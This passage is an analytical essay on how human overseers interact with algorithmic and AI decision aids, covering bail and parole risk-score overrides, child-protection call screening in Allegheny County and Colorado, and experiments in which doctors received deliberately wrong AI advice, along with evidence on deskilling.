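Random assignment also lets researchers compare the judge's accuracy with and without the advice, despite the missing outcomes. Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each group, and N people in each would behave if released without cash bail. N is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. Without the advice, the judge releases 750 people, of whom 600 behave and 150 don't. She has wrongly released 150 people and wrongly demanded cash from N − 600, which makes N − 450 mistakes. With the advice, she releases 740 people, of whom 595 behave and 145 don't. Her mistakes are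 then 145 + (N − 595), which is also N − 450, so the advice made no difference to her accuracy, whatever N is.

The real result was similar, in that the tool's advice didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent offences, mostly because it would have required cash bail from more people who wouldn't have missed court or committed a violent offence. A large language model in the judge's place also did worse, but models have changed so much since 2024 that this result is weak evidence about current ones.

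This result and the finding that a program beat 90% of judges can both be true, because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the program's cut-off to match each judge's release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the advice as the judge received it, which recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. Most defendants behave on release, so a strict cut-off produces many errors even if the tool ranks defendants well. The judge may have been right that the advice was too strict without being any better than the tool at judging which defendants were riskier.

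*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, also suggests that the tool's recommendations may be too severe unless a county gives heavy weight to preventing misconduct. It reports tentative signs that seeing the recommendations made the judge more lenient with women at every risk level, but stricter with men whom the tool rated as risky. If this pattern also appears in the full data, it could be a case of selective adherence.

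According to the review *Man and Machine* (2026), such tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In Kentucky, the recommendation changed the outcome for about one in twenty defendants near the cut-off, which is fairly consistent with that finding.

### Overrides in Georgia's parole system

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a study of parole, seems to support human discretion. It covers people paroled from Georgia's prisons between 2013 and 2015. A program scored each person from 1 to 10 and recommended standard, high or specialised supervision, but officers could override the recommendation. In the 8,352 cases near the cut-offs, officers chose closer supervision than recommended in 1,254 cases and lighter supervision in 941.

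After adjusting for other differences, people under closer supervision than the program advised were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to have a new arrest within three years. Lighter supervision than advised made no clear difference. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers can identify people who benefit from stricter supervision, and can save resources by supervising others less without increasing reoffending.

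The evidence for the first claim is weak. Assamidanov and Powell say that officers were assigned to parolees at random, but they compare parolees who got an override with those who didn't, and officers chose whom to override. They argue that officers chose riskier people, so the true benefit is probably larger than it looks. Their figures on this are mixed. The people who got closer supervision had more arrests for violence, but they were slightly older and had fewer arrests for felonies and drugs. The analysis adjusts for many such differences, but not for whatever else the officers knew.

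Even if the overrides reduced arrests, the extra supervision may have been the cause, rather than the officers' judgement. Giving the same supervision to 1,254 people picked by the program might have worked just as well. The bail study avoids this problem by comparing judge and program at the same release rate, and a parole study could do the same by holding the total amount of supervision fixed. Powell also works for the department whose officers the study assesses. The federal probation officers discussed earlier mostly raised people's risk levels too, and their overrides made predictions worse.

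### Who should be allowed to override

If most judges do harm when they override the program, the obvious response is to limit overrides. A court could cap their number or require a supervisor's approval. If judges in the mid-Atlantic city had always followed the program, they would on average have reduced misconduct without jailing more people.

But this would also prevent the good overrides by the best 10% of judges, and it would give a great deal of power to whoever sets the cut-off. Kentucky's legislature could have chosen 4 or 14 with the same scores, and the choice would have affected most defendants in the state. In Dane County, always following the recommendations would have led to more mistakes. The results from one program therefore can't justify limiting overrides in another. In the Pennsylvania child-protection office covered in the next section, overrides seem to have helped.

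A cap also reduces the number of overrides without improving them. A judge allowed only ten a month might save them for the cases that upset her most, which are probably the ones where her judgement is worst. A court could instead restrict only harsh overrides, since they put people in jail whom the program recommends releasing. It would then have to count unaffordable bail as detention. Otherwise, judges could get round the rule by setting bail higher than the defendant can pay, much as Polish counsellors could change a profile by ticking a different answer.

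A less drastic option is to train judges. Angelova and colleagues suggest telling them to ignore race and to consider what a defendant can afford before setting money bail. They base this partly on a survey of 28 judges, in which low-skill judges gave more weight to race and high-skill judges gave more to mental health, drug problems and money. The advice seems sensible, and ignoring race needs no further justification. But nobody has shown that low-skill judges would make better decisions if they considered the same factors as high-skill judges. They might misjudge how much a defendant's mental illness matters, just as they misjudge the importance of a missing telephone number.

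The researchers also suggest giving judges regular feedback on released defendants who misbehaved. This could teach judges to detain more people, because they would hear about every bad release but never about a needless detention. It would be better to show each judge the misconduct rate among the defendants she releases, next to the program's rate at the same level of release.

Courts could also let only the best judges override, but they would struggle to identify them. Since skill seems to last, this could in theory keep the good overrides and stop most of the bad ones. However, the average judge in the study released about 500 people, so the misconduct rate among them has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The high-skill group beat the program by only 1.5 points. Reducing the margin to one point would require about 5,000 releases, which would take a judge more than thirty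 years at the same pace. Angelova and colleagues say their estimates are generally too imprecise to evaluate individual judges.

Defendants might also object that their chance of an exception would depend on which judge was on duty. Their chance of release already depends on the judge, with rates in the city ranging from just above 70% to over 95%. But a rule that openly gave some judges more power than others would be harder to defend, especially to an elected judge who lost power under it.

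A court could avoid choosing between judges by giving the program the facts that good judges use. This works well for facts that a clerk can record reliably. It is riskier for mental illness or addiction, because high-skill judges also set conditions such as treatment. A program that only recommends release or detention might just give ill people higher scores and keep more of them in jail.

Kentucky's example suggests a different approach, which is to change when judges risk blame. A legislature that wants fewer people in jail can recommend release for most defendants and make no recommendation for the rest. Judges can then point to the recommendation if they are criticized for leniency, and they never face extra blame for releasing someone against advice. The same method would work just as well for a government that wanted more people in jail. Kentucky set its cut-off in a public law, but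 if a company or a court official sets it, voters may never find out that anyone made the choice.

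## Child-protection call screening in Allegheny County

Staff at a child-protection hotline face risks similar to a bail judge's. If they ignore a report of neglect, a child may be badly hurt, but investigating a family that has done nothing wrong frightens the parents and may lead to a court removing the child. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), and can't investigate them all. Since August 2016, a program has scored most of these reports. Its users seem to have been better than most bail judges at telling when a score was wrong, although researchers studied different questions in the two settings.

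### The score and the exception rule

State law requires the county to investigate any report that meets the legal definition of abuse. Staff have discretion over the other reports, which mostly concern neglect. A call screener takes down the caller's account, looks up the family in the county's records and recommends whether to investigate. She then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a program that produces a score, and passes the file to a supervisor, who decides. If the county investigates, a colleague from another office, who doesn't see the score, visits the home.

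The first version of the tool combined two models. One estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if the county didn't investigate. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. Each model scored every child in the report from 1 to 20, and the screener saw only the highest score.

The tool labelled a report a "mandatory screen-in" if any child's foster-care score was 18 or more. The county then had to investigate unless a supervisor approved an exception and documented the reasons. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that 29% of children in discretionary cases got the label, and that supervisors decided against investigation for 21% of those children.

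The county has since changed the tool several times. The second version, from late 2018, stopped using records of welfare benefits. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, still describe the third version, from 2019, as the latest. For the highest scores, the screener now sees a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of a number, and a supervisor must still approve any decision not to investigate. For low scores in households without young children, a "Low Risk Protocol" notice recommends against investigating, but staff can investigate without special approval. Staff can therefore override the tool more easily to investigate a family than to leave one alone. A county may reasonably fear missing a case more than investigating needlessly, but the approval rule makes needless investigations harder to prevent.

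Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* presents the tool as still in use and describes its score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. An older version of the page described the score as the likelihood of future involvement in child welfare. The older wording was more accurate, because the model predicts whether a child will be removed from home. Caseworkers and courts decide on removals, and they can miss a child in danger or remove one who would have been safe. A screener can therefore accept the tool's prediction and still have a good reason to override it.

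### When the tool showed the wrong scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a fault in the first version of the screening tool. Some database queries for a family's history wrongly returned zero, so a parent with three earlier child-welfare cases, for example, might have been counted as having none. The researchers later recalculated the inputs from the county's records to find the score each family should have had. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but a few were more than 12 points too low.

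Researchers can plant wrong advice in a laboratory and see who follows it, but they could not ethically show hotline staff false scores about real children. The fault in the tool did this by accident, so it provides unusually direct evidence on automation bias. If screeners had simply deferred to the tool, families with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whatever their correct score was.

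Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others, so they avoided many omission errors. Investigators then opened a case or provided services for more than half of the families they visited whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Since investigators didn't see the scores, this suggests that the screeners had chosen well.

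Staff also avoided some commission errors. They investigated 66% of the reports that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that got the label by mistake. The difference between correctly and mistakenly labelled reports is larger, because the 66% includes both. Staff investigated about 45% of all reports in the study, so they would probably have investigated many of the mislabelled families even without deferring to the tool.

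The "correct" score in this study is only the score that a working tool would have shown, so the study can't establish whether staff noticed when the model itself was wrong about a family. The faulty zeros were also relatively easy to work around, because screeners could see the true history in the county's records. A screener who read those records and gave the score little weight would have made the same decisions even without noticing the error.

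Among families who should have had the mandatory label, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw. Yet that share had risen from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards. If the displayed score didn't affect whether staff investigated these families, it can't easily explain the rise. The tool may have led staff to take family history more seriously in general, or there may have been too few badly wrong scores to reveal an effect.

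The recalculated scores may also make the staff's decisions look better than they were. Some records changed after the call, for instance when staff identified a different person as the alleged perpetrator. If investigations tended to produce changes that raised the score, the tool would appear to have underestimated the risk in investigated families. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the faulty zeros.

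The study also doesn't show that exceptions to the rule were right more often than wrong. Suppose 20 of every 100 mandatory labels were mistakes. Staff declined to investigate 34 of the 100 families, including about 9 of the 20 with mistaken labels. In the other 25 cases, they rejected a label that the tool had calculated correctly. At those rates, most exceptions would fall on mistaken labels only if more than about 40% of all labels were mistaken, which seems unlikely when most scores were right or close. Many of those 25 exceptions may still have been good decisions, for example because an investigator had just visited the family, but we can't tell how many from this study.

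### Racial disparities with and without workers

About 13% of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but about half of the reports involve a Black child. Cheng and colleagues compared what staff did between August 2016 and May 2018 with what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. They used corrected scores in place of the faulty ones.

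| | Black children | White children | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone would investigate | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Staff with the tool investigated | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Staff overrode "investigate" | 31% | 35% | |
| Staff overrode "don't investigate" | 45% | 40% | |

The last two rows follow from Cheng and colleagues' totals. (Their text says staff investigated 29.5% of all white children against the tool's advice, but the totals imply 19.5%.) Unlike the headline result, these rows show that staff were slightly less likely to override the tool for a Black child than for a white one when it would have recommended an investigation, and slightly more likely to investigate the Black child when it wouldn't have.

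The gap shrank anyway, because overrides of any kind tend to bring two groups closer together. Following the tool's recommendations would have meant investigating more Black children, so staff had more Black children to take off the list and fewer to add. If staff had ignored race and overridden each kind of advice at its overall rate, the gap would have been about 5 points. If they had tossed a coin for every child, there would have been no gap. So the fall from 20 points to 9 doesn't by itself show that staff were correcting a bias in the tool. They may have had good reasons for treating the two groups differently, since Black children's scores could have been higher on average within each row.

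The researchers observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in 2021 to find out why staff disagreed with the tool. Staff complained that the score ignored what the caller had just said. One screener wanted to override a score of 20 because the child was already in custody and investigating the home would be pointless. Another wanted to investigate a family with a score of 11 because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, an earlier truancy case and serious dental problems.

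Staff also thought the tool overstated the risk for families who used public services. A family with private insurance can see a private therapist, and those visits do not appear in the county's data. The county replied that receiving benefits was associated with lower scores for 45% of families, although other public records could still raise a poor family's score. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary of the research for general readers, quotes a worker who thought a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

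Five of the screeners believed that callers reported Black families too readily. One described a white boy who needed nine root canals and whose dentist had never reported his parents. But most staff said they didn't decide by race, and one supervisor called the smaller gap an outcome rather than an intention. The interviews make it plausible that staff reduced some unfair differences, though they took place three years after the decisions in the data, when the county was using a newer version of the tool.

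GroupLens takes its figures from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) instead of the original paper, and still credits workers with reducing the racial disparity.

Cheng and colleagues found that the tool alone was better than staff at predicting the outcomes it was trained on, such as foster care placement. But staff were mainly trying to judge whether a child was in danger, not to predict foster care. The comparison is also imperfect because an investigation can itself lead to foster care, so nobody knows what would have happened to a child if staff had followed the tool instead.

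The county had also commissioned an independent evaluation from Stanford, which it describes in its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). According to Cheng and colleagues, the evaluation found that introducing the tool made decisions more accurate for children whom staff investigated, but perhaps slightly less accurate for the others. It also found that the tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations but may have widened the gap in accuracy.

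### A comparison with the years before the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that Cheng and colleagues' main comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They compared staff decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff were about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. It fell most for high-risk reports, by 6 points.

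This suggests that the exception rule helped reduce disparities by making it harder to treat high-scoring families differently. It doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding that staff with the tool had a smaller gap (9 points) than the tool alone (20 points). The gap for staff alone was 11 points.

A smaller gap could still be bad for children if staff had started to miss real danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore counted reports that staff didn't investigate and in which a child entered foster care within six months. These fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports involving white children, and from 3.0% to 2.7% of those involving Black children. This is encouraging, but foster care is again a proxy for harm. Other changes in the county could also have affected the results, although the researchers found no sign that the gap was already shrinking before 2016. Across all reports, the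 gap seems to have grown again in later years, while the improvement for high-risk reports lasted. Two of the three researchers helped design the tool, so an independent replication would be useful.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) tested a similar tool, built by some of the same designers, in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five workers heard the caller's report, discussed it and had to agree on whether to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of foster care. The tool didn't label any investigation mandatory, so staff had full discretion. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children.

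Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 34 fewer per 1,000 children, though the data are consistent with anything from 71 fewer visits per 1,000 to 3 more. An index that combined injuries with five other signs of possible maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). They had chosen the six components before the trial but not the way they combined them, so this borderline result deserves some caution. The trial found no significant change in the number of children taken into care or reported again.

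Teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they saw the tool's scores, and either way they were about as likely to investigate a family with a low score as one with a high score. So if the tool did help, it wasn't because teams followed it. But teams that saw the scores seem to have chosen better among families with the same score. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it hadn't. Children whom teams decided not to investigate also had somewhat fewer worrying hospital visits later if the team had seen the score.

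The teams' notes offer a possible explanation. When staff could see the score, they wrote more often about siblings, custody and what had changed since earlier reports. The score may have saved them the work of piecing together a family's history, leaving more time to consider the new allegation. Checking only how closely decisions matched the scores would have led to the conclusion that the tool had no effect.

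In the February 2026 version of their paper, Grimon and Mills corrected two results from earlier drafts. One had shown highly significant reductions in the differences in harm between groups of children, but the significance came from a problem with a software command. The other had suggested that seeing the score made investigations depend slightly less on it, but this result disappeared when the researchers removed 544 children whose teams hadn't used the tool. The new version still reports fewer investigations of Black children with low scores, but only 170 children in the trial were Black.

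### Why the results differ from bail

Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, points out that judges' overrides can disadvantage Black defendants, while overrides in child welfare may reduce racial disparities and improve accuracy. One plausible reason is that callers give screeners private information about what is happening now, which neither tool used. But bail judges also had private information, and most of them used it badly. In the faulty-score study, the missing facts were about the family's past, so the county's records probably helped screeners at least as much as the caller did.

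Teamwork may also have helped. In Allegheny County, a screener and a supervisor both consider each report, and they often ask nearby colleagues for advice. In Colorado, the tool reduced disparities more in larger teams, though team sizes weren't randomly assigned. But federal probation officers also needed a supervisor's approval for overrides, and their overrides made predictions worse. In the flight simulator experiments, pairs followed wrong advice as often as people working alone. A second person probably helps only if they examine the evidence themselves.

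De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that screeners had learned to read the records before the tool existed. This is reasonable, but bail judges had also made decisions before they had scores. The order of the work may matter more. An Allegheny screener assesses the family and makes a recommendation before running the tool, so she has her own view to compare with the score. The supervisor doesn't have this protection, because the score is already in the file. If the screeners' earlier experience explains the good results, those results may fade as the county hires people who have never worked without the tool.

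Another reason is that the studies used different tests. Angelova and colleagues tested whether bail judges chose better than a program that released the same number of people. The Allegheny studies don't make that comparison. Staff can be good at resisting scores based on faulty data and still predict foster care less well than the working tool, as Cheng and colleagues found. The Colorado trial shows that seeing a score may help staff make decisions, but not that staff were usually right when they disagreed with it. Grimon and Mills' simulations suggest that staff with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, but the trial didn't test the tool alone.

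### Families' say in the decision

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research arguing that child-welfare agencies watch some families too closely and make arbitrary decisions about them, and that tools such as Allegheny's build these biases into their scores. Letting a worker override the score doesn't solve this problem if she works for the same agency and reads the same records. Some critics fear that a county could remove the workers to save money, though Allegheny's leaders say they never let the tool decide alone.

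*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), however, cites research in which families and child-welfare workers thought some proposed uses of such tools would help considerably. That is a reason to ask families which uses they would accept, but it doesn't give an individual parent any say in her own case.

Parents have almost no say in either the tool's score or the screener's decision. Staff occasionally make a preliminary visit, but otherwise they decide from the caller's account and from records that the parents haven't checked. In Colorado, families who aren't investigated often never learn that anyone reported them. Consulting parents first could put a child in more danger by warning them, but this objection is much weaker once an investigator has visited. The county could then show parents the records behind the score and let them correct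 mistakes before the next call. Parents might have spotted some of the faulty zeros, although they would have had little reason to report an error that made their score too low.

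## Doctors given wrong advice by AI

The screeners in Allegheny County saw wrong scores because of a fault in the program. Medical researchers create the same situation on purpose by giving doctors old or invented cases with known answers, along with advice that appears to come from an AI, some of it wrong. No patient depends on the outcome, so the researchers can include as many errors as they need. The results matter to regulators because the US Food and Drug Administration, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to BMJ Future Health (2026).

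### Mammograms with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images. The category helps determine what happens to the patient next. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists thought an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

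| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average. They resisted wrong advice much better than the others but still got more than half of the mammograms that came with it wrong. If the percentages hold for the set of 40, the inexperienced group was right about 62% of the time overall and the very experienced group about 71%. The "AI" was wrong in three cases out of ten, so a radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%, almost as high as the very experienced group.

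Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done alone, and the effect of the advice depends on that baseline. A radiologist who would get 60% right unaided gains 20 points from right advice and loses 40 from wrong advice, while one who would get 75% right gains only about 5 and loses about 55. The review *Augmentation or erosion* praises the study for comparing each radiologist with herself, but cautions that the simulated AI makes it hard to apply the figures directly to practice.

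A doctor's wrong answer also doesn't prove that she deferred to the AI, because she might have made the mistake on her own. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee doctors reading breast images, therefore counts an answer as automation bias only when it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This is a better measure, though a trainee could still arrive at the same wrong answer independently.

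Having doctors read the same images with and without the AI deals with both problems. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain. In some scans the AI had marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

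Each of these percentages is based on only 30 readings, so they can't establish that experts are immune. Some of the false alarms were harmless variations in the arteries, which a specialist may know well. An expert in a narrow task may dismiss a familiar kind of false alarm but still accept a wrong BI-RADS category, because the boundaries between categories are less clear.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

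More recent trials have used language models, which can give a diagnosis and fluent reasons for it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources whenever they thought it useful.

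Half of the doctors received ChatGPT's six recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of them. About 70% of participants chose to consult the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three doctors who didn't know which group a participant was in then marked the answers, giving points for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about six points. The first group's preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%.

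These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because both groups received good advice on the other three cases. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points.

The course didn't make the doctors immune to the wrong advice. All of them had taken it, so the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it. The course may well have helped somewhat, as training did for the students in the flight simulator experiments.

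The trial also had no group working without a chatbot. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a separate randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, who found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing the clinicians a visual explanation of the AI's reasoning didn't eliminate the harm.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the Pakistani trial, tested whether a warning would help doctors. In it, 72 doctors with AI training received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained errors. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's average accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a number that estimated how accurate that recommendation was. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true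 benefit could be from about 1 to 14 points.

The ratings were averages from three language models from different families. Unlike a general reminder to be careful, they show the doctor which cases to check. But researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's answers, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. A disease rare enough to mislead ChatGPT may also mislead the other models, and the light would then be green when the doctor most needs a warning. A trial using the chatbot's own errors would be a harder test of the ratings.

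### An AI that stopped working

In those experiments the advice was unreliable throughout. A hospital's AI might instead work well for months and then break. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues imitated this situation in a trial, published as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026.

The 48 participants listened to recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The article calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were junior doctors and 11 were experienced doctors. The researchers told them that the AI had been right 96% of the time in its makers' tests. But the researchers had edited its recommendations to get steadily worse over four blocks of ten recordings. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the heart sound also came from a different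 recording, as a further sign that something had gone wrong.

| Block | AI was right | Participants' final answers were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | More than 60%, but less often than without advice |
| 3 | 50% | More than 50%, but less often than without advice |
| 4 | 0% | 58% |

The article states the averages for the first and last blocks and shows the other two in a chart. The figures for accuracy without advice come from 24 participants who answered once before seeing the AI's recommendation. Their first answers were about equally accurate in all four blocks, so accuracy with advice fell because the AI's recommendations got worse, not because the recordings got harder.

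The participants made both kinds of error in the same session. They would have done better in the first block by accepting every recommendation, so they must have rejected some good advice. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two options, so they followed wrong advice 42% of the time.

After ten wrong recommendations in a row, only six of the 48 reported that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked explicitly whether the system had changed, the number rose to 18.

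This is less strange than it sounds, because participants weren't told whether their answers were right. Their only clues were the mismatched pictures and how often they disagreed with the AI. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time on her own and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. On average, she would disagree with it on between two and three of the ten recordings in the first block, between four and five in the second, five in the third and eight in the last. She could easily attribute the first increase to a few difficult recordings.

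Disagreement in eight cases out of ten is harder to overlook, but a doctor may conclude that her own judgment is getting worse. There is some evidence for this. Among participants who answered before seeing the advice, confidence in those first answers fell over the session, although their accuracy didn't. Schlicker and colleagues note that confidence fell sooner than trust in the AI, but by the end both had fallen by an average of a little over a third of a point on a five-point scale.

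### Judging before seeing the advice

The 24 participants who answered first had to commit to a classification before the recommendation appeared, and could then change it. This is a form of what psychologists call cognitive forcing, a well-known remedy for deference. A doctor who sees "abnormal" before she listens may hear what she expects to hear, an effect known as anchoring. If she has already listened and decided, she has her own reasons to weigh against the machine's answer.

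Committing first also creates a record of what she thought without the advice, a record the benefits office lacked. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends the technique for both reasons.

The earlier evidence for asking people to judge before they see an AI's advice was encouraging but mixed. According to *Who Goes First* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), Buçinca and colleagues had found that lay people who judged first relied less on wrong advice, while Green and Chen had found only a marginal gain in accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues then tried the approach with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers straight away, and eight had to record their own first.

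The vets who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. On the findings where experts were least likely to disagree about the truth, the results were:

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the advice at once | 96% correct | 62% correct |
| Judged first | 94% correct | 66% correct |

The AI was right far more often than it was wrong, so the small loss in the left column applied to more findings and roughly cancelled the larger gain in the right one. Over all findings, the first group was right 91% of the time and the second 90%, while the AI alone scored 94%. Judging first made the vets more independent but not noticeably better at telling good advice from bad. They changed only about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI. Judging first took no extra time, which surprised the researchers.

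Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a larger study of skin conditions, with nearly 800 participants, which also found that both doctors and lay people deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming a view. Experienced primary care doctors kept their accuracy when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, while medical students were more deferential.

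Schlicker and colleagues therefore expected the participants who judged first to cope better as the AI failed. They did no better overall and did worse in the last block, where 52% of their final answers were right, compared with 65% in the other group.

The pattern across all four blocks was statistically significant, but the gap in the last block looks much less certain on its own. The spread of scores in the article implies a 95% range from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. That is too uncertain to conclude that judging first backfires, but it makes a large benefit unlikely in the block where a safeguard should have helped most.

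Arithmetic suggests one reason. Let a be the doctor's accuracy alone and r the AI's, and suppose again that their mistakes are unrelated. With two options, if they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is

r(1 − a) / [r(1 − a) + a(1 − r)].

A doctor who is right 80% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time should conclude that the AI is right in 86% of their disagreements. She should therefore nearly always change her answer when they disagree, however carefully she reached it. If she knew that the AI's accuracy had dropped to 60%, the figure would be 27% and she should keep her answer. Answering before she sees the AI's answer doesn't tell her how far to trust it, and the 96% figure the researchers had given her was badly out of date.

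Much of the deference in this trial may therefore have been a reasonable response to false information. If so, the hospital would need to give doctors current figures on the AI's accuracy, because a figure from the manufacturer's original test can encourage them to abandon correct diagnoses.

The same reasoning may explain why the vets hardly ever changed their answers, while the heart-sound participants evidently did so more often. The vets were specialists with a median of nine years' experience, doing a familiar job. Nearly half of the participants in the heart-sound trial reported no professional experience, and they rated their own skill with a stethoscope as middling. The researchers found no effect of experience on their results, but with only 11 experienced doctors they could easily have missed one.

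The new trial shows that committing to a judgement is not enough to protect people from bad advice. It does not contradict the finding that, at least in other tasks, people tend to agree more with advice when they see it first. It also makes it less likely that Allegheny County's good results came simply from screeners assessing a family before they saw the score.

The trial has other limits. Every participant completed the four blocks in the same order, so tiredness could have affected the results. The AI's accuracy and the picture on the screen both failed in the last block, so nobody can tell which mattered more. Real doctors would also have the patient in front of them. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with an AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. If the AI is good, the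 order of opinions may make little difference to doctors' average performance.

### Loss of skill

Doctors can catch an AI's mistakes only if they can still do the work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined whether doctors lost skill after four Polish centres introduced an AI to point out polyps, small growths in the bowel. The study compared colonoscopies done without the AI by experienced doctors in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in about 28% of the earlier patients and 22% of the later ones.

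A drop of six percentage points is large for such a short time. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the AI to highlight polyps and searched the screen less thoroughly. If so, they would be prone to omission errors even when using the AI, because they would miss polyps that it failed to highlight. But the study was observational and compared two periods, so it can't rule out that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors were busier. Settling the matter would take a trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the AI for some months, then tested all of them without it.

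Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet she has to take over in the rare and difficult cases that the machine can't handle. Mitchell and colleagues write mainly about AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. They think the problem is worse with agents because an agent produces more material than anyone can review.

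Some of the evidence in this position paper is thin. It relies partly on programmers' own accounts of losing concentration and on early measurements of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, neither of which shows that specialists lose their skill. The paper answers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine offers results to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and asks for approval. This distinction is fair, but it applies less well to an AI that marks a polyp for a doctor who is already looking at the bowel.

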